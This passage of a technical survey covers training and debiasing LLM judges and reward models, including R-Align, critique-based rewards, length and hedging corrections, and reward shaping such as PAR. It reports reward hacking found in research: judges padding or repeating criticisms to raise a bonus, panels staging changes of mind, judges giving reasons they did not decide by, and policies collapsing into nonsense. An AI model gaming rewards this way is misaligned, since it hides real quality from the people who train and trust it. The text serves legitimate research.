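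The panel format creates shortcuts too. A wrong final verdict still earns 0.3 for outcome if any speaker began with the right one, so the judge gains by having its speakers disagree. Under the discussion reward, a unanimous panel that skips the discussion earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while a panel in which a speaker changes sides earns 1 if right and 0.3 if wrong. Staging a change of mind therefore never lowers this reward, and raises it when the verdict is wrong. The efficiency reward counteracts this by penalizing discussions that turn a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

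Qian and colleagues cite the accuracy of changed votes as evidence that the discussions are genuine, but speakers who merely switched to a verdict already decided would produce about the same figures. Changed votes led to correct answers 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, while the judge's verdicts were right 91.3% and 87.5% of the time overall. Removing any one of the discussion, efficiency and format rewards lowered RewardBench accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 points, so all three do seem to help.

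### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and the other was the Reward Reasoning Model, a specialized judge with 32 billion parameters. They trained the same 8B policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, and the other got much worse.

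They traced the difference to "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts that come with the wrong reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the judge prefers the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. To measure this, they first use Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair of replies. For HelpSteer3, it merges the annotators' written comments. For the other two benchmarks, it gets only the label and writes a justification for it. Gemini then picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge named them. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of the specialized judge's failed this check.

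The R-Align training method gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, does the checking during training because Gemini would be too expensive. The table shows the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and the eight-benchmark average scores of policies trained with them. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

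| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the 14B judge on outcomes made it more accurate but made its reasons worse on all three benchmarks. R-Align improved both, and its policies beat those from outcome-trained judges by just over 2 points. Part of that gain came from math. On the 2025 AIME competition, the policy scored 67.6% before training, 64.2% after training with R-Align's 8B judge, and 58.3% after training with the outcome-trained 8B judge. The policy trained with R-Align's 8B judge did worse on instruction following, where its score fell from 32.0% to 26.9%. In all these runs,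 a response lost if it exceeded a reference answer's length by more than a margin of 40% to 60%, so the results provide little evidence about whether R-Align prevents padding.

Lai and colleagues also argue that checking a judge's reasons predicts its usefulness better than checking its accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of all verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. Most of this gap comes from one of the seven judges, the specialized one whose policy deteriorated. Without it, the figures in their tables give correlations of 0.90 for right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy.

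A judge could satisfy R-Align's check by listing many possible reasons, probably including the decisive one. It could also learn to write the expected reason while deciding on some other basis, since the check covers only the text. The checker's instructions are to reject vague or invented reasons, and the policies' gains suggest that the training did more than improve the wording. But there is little evidence that Gemini's checks are reliable. They agreed well with human checks (an F1 score of 0.90), but on only 53 verdicts, all from Qwen3-14B.

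The references can themselves be biased. When Gemini sees only a label, it is instructed to justify that label, citing tone, brevity or formatting if the responses don't differ in substance. If labelers chose a response for its formatting, the reference may cite formatting, and R-Align will then reward the judge for giving the same reason.

### Learning from written feedback

Wang and colleagues use human critiques from HelpSteer3 to help set the judge's reward. Another language model extracts the main points from the judge's critique and the human one, then measures their overlap. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared main points. The judge earns −1 for an invalid format and 0 for a wrong verdict. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the overlap exceeds 0.5.

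The bonus led to two forms of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues first measured overlap by recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to list many criticisms so that some would match, and its benchmark accuracy fell as its reward rose. They switched to F1, which also counts how many of the judge's points match, so padding the list lowers the score. Late in longer runs, the judge began repeating identical criticisms. The bonus rose again while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, until the researchers instructed the comparing model to check for repeats.

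Few pairs have human critiques, so Wang and colleagues train another model to predict the reward for the rest, and keep updating it as the judge changes. A 7B judge averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks with the critique bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the average with the bonus, but its seven results average 63.4%.) The effect on a policy was larger. Four language models compared answers from a policy trained with this judge to answers from one trained with an outcome-only judge. They preferred the first policy's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%. The preferred policy also wrote shorter responses.

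A bonus of this kind still gives one number to a whole assessment. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use an annotator's written reason for the label to correct individual tokens. The judge first writes an assessment without this feedback. The same model then takes the feedback as input and recomputes its next-token probabilities at each position in the assessment. Training moves the judge's original probabilities towards the new ones by reducing the KL divergence between the two distributions. This works even when every sample in a group reaches the same verdict, because the signal doesn't depend on differences between samples.

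If the judge imitates the informed version everywhere, it may memorize the name of a criterion without learning when that criterion matters. For example, if the annotator wrote "correctly includes", the informed version gives the word "Correctness" a 97% probability as the next criterion. Elsewhere, feedback makes the model less certain. When judging one story, the model gave originality an 83% probability, until feedback about verifiable facts spread the probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. Hong and colleagues therefore train on only the 30% of tokens where feedback sharpens the distribution least or spreads it most.

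Compared with outcome-based reinforcement learning, this raised a 30B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 80.5% on RM-Bench's chat questions and from 71.8% to 79.2% on RewardBench 2's factuality questions. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.2% on RewardBench 2's math questions, where the criterion is clear from the start. The choice of tokens matters, since average accuracy over both benchmarks was 82.5% when training on the selected tokens, 80.2% on all tokens and 79.6% on a random 30%.

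Self-distillation doesn't train the judge on a score that it could inflate, but the judge can still learn to write as if it had read the feedback. It may claim an error that it never found, and Hong and colleagues list hallucination among the known risks of self-distillation. They haven't trained a policy with their judge, but they have used it to pick the best of eight creative-writing responses. Its choices beat a reference answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the outcome-trained judge.

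## Removing a known bias from an existing judge

A developer who knows that a judge favors long answers can correct the bias without retraining the judge. The simplest method subtracts a fixed number of points per word, which assumes that each extra word raises the score by the same known amount. Fitting a curve of score against length and subtracting it allows the effect to vary, but assumes that quality is unrelated to length. Removing a direction from the model's internal representations avoids both assumptions, but the developer needs examples that isolate the bias, and the model has to represent the bias mostly along that direction.

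### A fixed penalty

The corrected score is

r′ = r − λ · length,

where λ is the price of each extra word or character. Length earned its own correction early on. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), policies that trained with PPO purely to write longer answers did about as well in simulated comparisons as policies that trained on a reward model.

λ is hard to choose because reward models use very different scales. A common value is 0.001 points per character, which takes 1 point off an answer with 1,000 extra characters. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between preferred and rejected answers of 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points for the AllenAI model. A 1-point penalty is about a tenth of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B and more than a third for the AllenAI model. The older DeBERTa model gives preferred answers an average score of only 0.51, so the same penalty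 would overwhelm its scores.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared two corrections for length bias, a penalty of 0.001 per character and a curve fitted to each reward model. Five language models wrote answers under instructions to answer normally, in detail, or concisely, and reward models judged the answers. The paper measured how much each language model's win rate varied with the instruction. Across eight reward models with a strong length bias, this variation ranged from 12% to 38% with the penalty and from 9% to 12% with the fitted curve.

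The right length penalty, λ per character, also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of the pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with about 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same λ changes many more verdicts on AlpacaEval. Under a KL penalty of strength β, subtracting λ · length from the reward multiplies a response's probability by e^(−λ·length/β) before normalization. With λ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, 500 extra characters lower a response's reward by only half a point but make it about 150 times less likely relative to a shorter one.

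### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues estimate the bias from the judge's own scores. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x,y) = r*(x,y) + b(length of y).

If the true reward r* doesn't vary with length on average, any trend in the scores as answers get longer must come from the bias b. The developer can then fit a curve to the trend and subtract it.

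The fitting method is locally weighted regression (LOWESS). To find the curve's height at a given length, it fits a straight line to the scores of the responses closest to that length, by default a third of the data. Closer responses get more weight. If the farthest of them is 400 characters from the given length, a response 100 characters away gets a weight of 0.95 and one 300 characters away gets 0.19. The method then gives less weight to responses with unusual scores and fits the line again, three times in all. The correction needs no labels and takes 30 seconds for 300,000 scores on a single CPU.

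The method needs enough responses at each length and a bias that changes gradually. Its most doubtful assumption is that true quality doesn't depend on length. In the invented length data, the judge gave longer answers a bonus of 0.41 points, and it could detect an error in the shorter answer in 20 of the 100 pairs and in the longer answer in 5. If it takes off 2 points for each error it detects, longer answers score 0.41 + (20 × 2 − 5 × 2)/100 = 0.71 points more than shorter ones on average. A fitted curve would subtract all 0.71 points, so the judge would favor the shorter of two equally good answers by 0.30 points.

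On RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points. Five models did worse, by at most about 1 point. These gains are hard to interpret because the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the hardest chat questions. A judge can therefore gain accuracy on this test just by becoming biased towards short answers. Huang and colleagues got the largest average gain by subtracting 1.4 times the fitted curve, which is more than the estimated bias.

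Training results are better evidence. Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to label data for DPO, with two language models and two reward models. In all four pairings, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7 to 10 points higher than with training on the original scores, and answers were 15% to 24% shorter. A fixed penalty produced much of this improvement. For a Llama model paired with one of the reward models, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with the curve.

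The same procedure works for any feature that a program can count. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because longer answers tend to have more formatting and their method doesn't account for the overlap.

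The method uses one curve for the responses to all prompts, so it removes the pooled correlation with length but not necessarily the correlation within each prompt. When Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models on AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) fits the curve of reward against length with a small neural network whose only input is the response's length. The network is trained so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. For one reward model, the curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in places. A straight-line penalty fits such a bias badly. Suppose a judge adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens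 and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias in short answers, but it takes 3 points off a 300-token answer that had gained only 1.

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the network learns the shape of the bias but not its size, and a developer can't subtract its output from the reward to remove the bias. Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model with an added loss that discourages correlation with the network's output, updating the two models in turn. With a 7B model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

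### Removing a direction inside the model

Because a program can't count hedging as easily as it counts words, Fein and colleagues look for the bias in the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a response. They call their method mechanistic reward shaping.

The last layer of a reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h. The reward head then converts h into a score, usually by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. To find the direction that represents hedging, Fein and colleagues take their matched pairs of hedged and direct answers. They average h over each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives the direction p. For every new response, they replace h with

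h′ = h − α(pᵀh)p

before applying the reward head. Here pᵀh is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, nothing is left along p.

If a response has h = (3, 4), with p = (1, 0) and reward head weights w = (0.5, 0.5), its original reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Since pᵀh = 3, the correction at α = 1 gives h′ = (0, 4), and the reward falls to 2.0. The reward for a second response with h = (1, 5) falls from 3.0 to 2.5, so the correction moves the second response ahead of the first.

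With a linear reward head, the correction equals a penalty:

r′ = r − α(wᵀp)(pᵀh).

The term pᵀh replaces the word count, and α(wᵀp) replaces λ. If the reward head doesn't use the direction, wᵀp is zero and the reward doesn't change. The correction gets its sign from wᵀp, so the same procedure removes a bias toward long answers from one model and a bias against them from another. With a fixed penalty, the developer has to know beforehand which bias the judge has.

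Fein and colleagues found the length direction from pairs of concise and expanded correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Expanding the correct solution should not change accuracy. The table shows how much it did, and how the correction affected performance on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Change from expanding the solution, before correction | After correction | RewardBench 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
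| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 89.4% | 89.5% |

The correction substantially improved the verdicts of three of the newer models on long solutions and barely changed their verdicts on concise ones. The DeBERTa model's gap between long and concise solutions closed because its accuracy on long ones fell from 84% to 47%. It could judge by little besides length, and this kind of correction cannot teach a model to judge by anything else.

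Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. Fein and colleagues report that the correction passes a statistical test for not making the models worse, but the test allows a loss of up to 5 points, about the difference between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The observed losses are more reassuring than the test result because none exceeded 2.2 points.

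The results for hedging are stronger. The correction brought the penalty for hedging a correct answer, which had averaged 22.6 points, within 4 points of zero for every model. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it could pick out the correct answer and 34% when it couldn't. Removing the blanket penalty thus revealed that the model could partly distinguish when a hedge is appropriate. The direction also worked on unfamiliar text. In the 257 cases where the correction changed a model's choice on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the newly chosen answers 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the original choices.

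The correction for the order of multiple-choice options helped some models but not others. On grade-school math, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 28 to 4 points for the DeBERTa model but stayed just under 8 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Choosing among 64 responses

Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction in best-of-N sampling, using the same 64 responses per AlpacaEval prompt as in their measurements of within-prompt correlations. The direction from math problems might not suit open-ended requests, so they computed a new one. They had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 293 other prompts, then subtracted the average activations of the two shortest responses from those of the two longest to get the new direction.

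The mean absolute within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the responses chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it, with length-adjusted win rates of 51% to 54%. The AllenAI model's rate was 46%, although its correlation with length had moved closer to zero. The new direction may explain this, because the longest and shortest responses to a prompt can differ in substance as well as length, and removing the difference between them may also remove information about quality.

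On 807 held-out GSM8K questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their scores already had almost no correlation with length among the 64 candidates, so there was little to correct.

### How much of the direction to remove

The strength α matters most when a direction encodes both a bias and useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would give its highest score to the high-confidence version when it can identify the correct answer, and to the low-confidence version when it can't. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and the model's correctness.

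| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which were initially better calibrated. Their preference for confident statements partly reflected whether they could answer the question, and full removal erased that information along with the bias. Setting α = 1.5 leaves −0.5 times the original component along p, so the model now penalizes what it used to reward. In the worked example, h′ becomes (−1.5, 4) and the reward drops to 1.25.

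No single α suits every model, and the only way to find the right one is to test several values on questions with known answers. The correction therefore requires labeled data, though it doesn't require retraining.

### Why it fails for agreement and style

To reduce the models' bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates answers matching the user's suggestion from answers that don't. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16% on BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks. But on questions that the model had answered wrongly by itself, agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%. The AllenAI model got worse in both respects on math questions. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96% to 28%.

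Deferring to the user can be sensible when a judge can't answer a question by itself. The direction p represents an answer's agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right, so subtracting it removes sensible deference along with the undue kind. To remove only undue deference, a developer would need a direction that represents agreement specifically with wrong suggestions.

Fein and colleagues looked for such a direction by training a linear classifier on the reward model's activations to tell agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, whereas a similar classifier for telling long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00.

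They expect style bias to be hard to correct for a similar reason, since removing a style that correlates with good answers would also remove some evidence of quality. They also argue that style arises from many features that vary with the prompt. However, they don't report trying to remove it, so the evidence is more limited for style than for agreement.

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into "low-complexity" ones (length, hedging and position), which can be reduced by removing a direction, and "high-complexity" ones (agreement and style), which are hard to reduce this way. This division helps developers decide where to try this simple correction first. The high-complexity biases may still have a simple representation, because another layer or a different set of matched pairs might give a cleaner direction.

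The classifier tests add less support than they seem to. The length classifier separates answers with the feature from answers without it, while the agreement classifier has the harder task of separating two kinds of answer that both have the feature. After the researchers removed one direction, the classifier's scores for style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, and its scores for length fell to 0.51–0.77. By this measure, a single direction captures style about as completely as one captures length. A classifier can also detect a feature that the reward head doesn't use, so its success doesn't show that the feature affects the reward score.

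Other methods make finer edits to a reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) passes the activations at selected layers through a sparse autoencoder, sets the features associated with Markdown formatting to zero, and converts the rest back into activations. This does not require training the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) criticizes existing edits of this kind for applying a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance.

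### Overcorrection

A correction that is too strong turns a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones, and the judge may then choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for correctness and 0.3 points per 100 words, and the developer subtracts 0.7 points per 100 words, leaving a net penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words. A correct answer that is 200 words longer than a wrong one still scores 0.2 points higher, but one that is 300 words longer scores 0.2 points lower.

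The newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests already favor short answers, so a developer who assumed the opposite and added a length penalty would make the bias worse.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that two existing methods for removing length bias overcorrected in reward models trained on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions. The ordinary model's scores correlated with length at 0.51, and its accuracy was 62.2%. ODIN brought the correlation to −0.07 and accuracy to 57.9%, while a method that changes the training data brought them to −0.11 and 59.1%. Bu and colleagues also divided the test pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" ones, according to how the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers compared. ODIN cut the error rate on length-neutral pairs from 64% to 39% but raised it on length-sensitive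 pairs from 19% to 45%.

A judge can be expected to lose some accuracy when it stops using a feature that predicts people's choices, so these figures alone don't prove that the judges became worse. Bu and colleagues therefore also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy from the method that changes the data wrote answers less than half as long. It won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, while ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%. GPT-4o may favor longer answers, which would exaggerate these losses.

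A correction can overcorrect because it is too strong or because it has the wrong target. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a developer can fix the first problem by weakening the correction, but that this generally doesn't help when the correction removes a part of the feature that reflects real quality. They later re-tested the fitted curve and the removed direction under best-of-N selection and found cases where each made the chosen answers worse. They also found that a length penalty in GRPO training made a policy overconfident.

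Bu and colleagues' own method lets the value of length depend on the prompt. Their reward model has a quality score q and a length score l, as in ODIN, but it keeps the length score and multiplies it by a weight g that it computes from the prompt x:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x) · l(x,y).

A request for a detailed explanation can then get a larger weight than a simple factual question. The model's accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the ordinary model's, and its correlation with length was −0.02. The policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28%. This method requires training a new reward model, but a developer can apply a simpler version to an existing one. Huang and colleagues multiply their fitted curve by an adjustable constant, which the developer could lower for requests that call for long answers.

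## Turning a judge's scores into a training reward

A developer who has corrected a judge's known biases still has to choose which number to train the policy on. The judge's raw score has no fixed scale, can take extreme values, and can vary so widely that PPO's critic has trouble predicting it. Simple transforms of the score help with these problems. Most of them keep the order of the judge's scores, so they can limit how far training pushes the policy toward a spurious preference, but they can't remove that preference from the scores.

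### Problems with raw scores

Only score differences within a prompt are meaningful, so a score of 5 may mark an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. The typical size of these differences also varies between reward models, by several-fold in Fein and colleagues' tests, so the same β restrains a policy much less with some reward models than with others.

Raw scores also keep rewarding improvements that hardly matter. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that a judge expects to beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second scores ln 999 − ln 99 ≈ 2.3 points higher. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. A reader would barely notice the difference between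 the responses, and a learned judge probably can't measure it reliably.

Some errors may be very rare but enormous, which gives their distribution a heavy tail. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that a KL penalty can fail in this case. The penalty for making a response more likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the error can grow much faster. Suppose a judge mistakenly adds 10,000 points to responses that the reference policy writes once in 100 million attempts. A policy that writes them 1% of the time gains an average of 100 points, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.13. The other 99% of its responses stay the same, so true quality hardly changes. If the reward had to lie between 0 and 1, the same shift could add at most 0.01.

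Large scores cause a separate problem for PPO's critic, which learns by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. An error of 10 points adds 100 times as much to the loss as an error of 1, so a few extreme scores can dominate the critic's training, and its errors then distort the policy's updates. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much steadier when they bounded the reward. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², but with their discount factor of 0.999 this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the steadier loss. A simple argument gives a much tighter limit if we ignore the KL penalty, because the policy then receives only one reward per response, and a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

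### Clipping and rescaling

Some transforms use statistics collected during training. Let μ and s be the running mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, and let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest scores so far.

- Clipping replaces any score outside the range from μ − s to μ + s with the nearest end of that range.
- Mean–standard-deviation scaling uses (r − μ)/s.
- Min–max scaling uses (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min).

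Clipping removes the incentive to push a score past the upper limit, but only temporarily, because the limit rises with μ as the policy's scores rise. Mean–standard-deviation scaling fixes the scale but sets no limit. Min–max scaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but a single extreme score can squeeze all the others together. If the scores so far are −2, 2, 4, 8 and 1,000, the first four all receive rewards below 0.01.

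### Measuring against a reference response

Wang and colleagues derive a transform from a definition of success. They count a response as good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt, which under the Bradley–Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want the policy to write each response with a probability proportional to

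π_ref(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β).

The best policy under a KL penalty, π_ref(y|x) · exp(reward/β)/Z(x), takes this form if the reward is

log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref).

This log-sigmoid transform rises almost linearly below the reference and flattens above it. With β = 1, training now raises the probability of the response that wins 99.9% of the time, relative to the one that wins 99%, by a factor of only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01.

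The reference score, r_ref, has to suit the prompt. To train for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they set it to the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected for a shift that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref made the results worse, because a raw score of zero has no particular meaning.

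The transform also changes the result of adding two judges' scores. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw score. If the two judgments are independent, each response's transformed scores add up to the logarithm of its chance of meeting both standards. That chance is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so with β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

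Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR):

r′ = σ(r − r_ref).

r_ref is the average score of several responses from the reference policy, although one response worked about as well as ten. Because training starts from the reference policy, most scores begin near r_ref, where the sigmoid is steepest. The table applies all five transforms to the same five scores, with r_ref = 2 and no earlier scores.

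| Judge's score | Clipping | Mean–standard deviation | Min–max | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0 | −1.41 | 0.00 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.58 | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.0 | −0.17 | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

With PAR, the first two points above the reference add 0.38 to the reward and the last four add 0.002. The log-sigmoid flattens high scores just as strongly but has no lower limit. Raising a response's score from −6 to −2 adds 4.0 to the reward under the log-sigmoid and 0.02 under PAR, so PAR also gives a policy little reward for improving very poor responses.

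### How well PAR works

Fu and colleagues compared the transforms on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B. They first trained it to imitate the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and then ran PPO for one pass through the same prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's AlpacaEval 2 answers with those of the model before PPO. They also tested ODIN and WARM, which here averaged the weights of five reward models.

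| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| none (model before PPO) | 50.0% | 899 |
| unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| mean–standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Win rates near zero mean the policy collapsed. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a policy trained on unshaped scores strung together technical terms that meant nothing. In a second epoch, the win rates of min–max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high.

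The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of shaping, because the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.005). In a separate test, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any shaping. The same β also gives a stronger penalty relative to smaller rewards, which favors PAR and min–max scaling over raw scores. ODIN's collapse is another reason to be cautious about the comparison, because ODIN had improved policies in its original tests with PPO.

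PAR mainly prevents a good policy from getting worse. Fu and colleagues report that it does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, so a developer who stops an unshaped run at the right moment loses little. PAR makes it easier to stop at a good moment, because the win rate stays high for longer and the reward levels off around the same time.

The benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. On another preference dataset, unshaped PPO drove the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while PAR kept training stable. The effect was smaller with GRPO. A Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores and ended at 62% with PAR. DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, reached 74%. Qwen3-4B-Base never collapsed, and under GRPO it did slightly better with unshaped scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

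The win rates come from language models, but a small human evaluation supports them. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from PAR policies and the model before PPO. They preferred the PAR policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to GPT-5 nano's 68.5%.

### Why a judge needs to spread its scores

Flattening high scores also shrinks the differences from which a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through the reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two sampled responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

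(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because it depends only on the order of the scores, so training can be slow even with a judge that ranks every pair correctly.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model in place of people's true preferences. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate judge with low variance. They then trained a 2.8B policy with this judge and with five ordinary reward models, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. The compressed judge had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary models. The ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, yet several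 of them raised the true reward faster than the compressed judge did. Across the six judges, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

In the first couple of epochs, training was slower even with the original, uncompressed stand-in for true preferences than with one of the ordinary models. The ordinary models lost this advantage in longer runs, where the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Higher variance in a judge's scores speeds up learning whether or not the scores are accurate. In a second experiment with publicly available judges, training on the judge with the highest variance raised that judge's own reward the most, but the judge was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise equally well.

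PAR therefore trades learning speed for stability. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the reference score and about 0.0025 six points above it, so small score differences between responses produce reward differences about 100 times smaller there, and the reward variance is about 10,000 times smaller. This is useful if the judge's high scores are unreliable, but if they are accurate, the policy stops learning from prompts on which it could still improve.

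### How GRPO undoes the flattening

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can enlarge the differences that PAR has shrunk. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four responses, again with r_ref = 2.

| Judge's scores in the group | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages from PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 12 | −1.17, −0.65, 0.39, 1.43 | −1.68, 0.18, 0.75, 0.76 |
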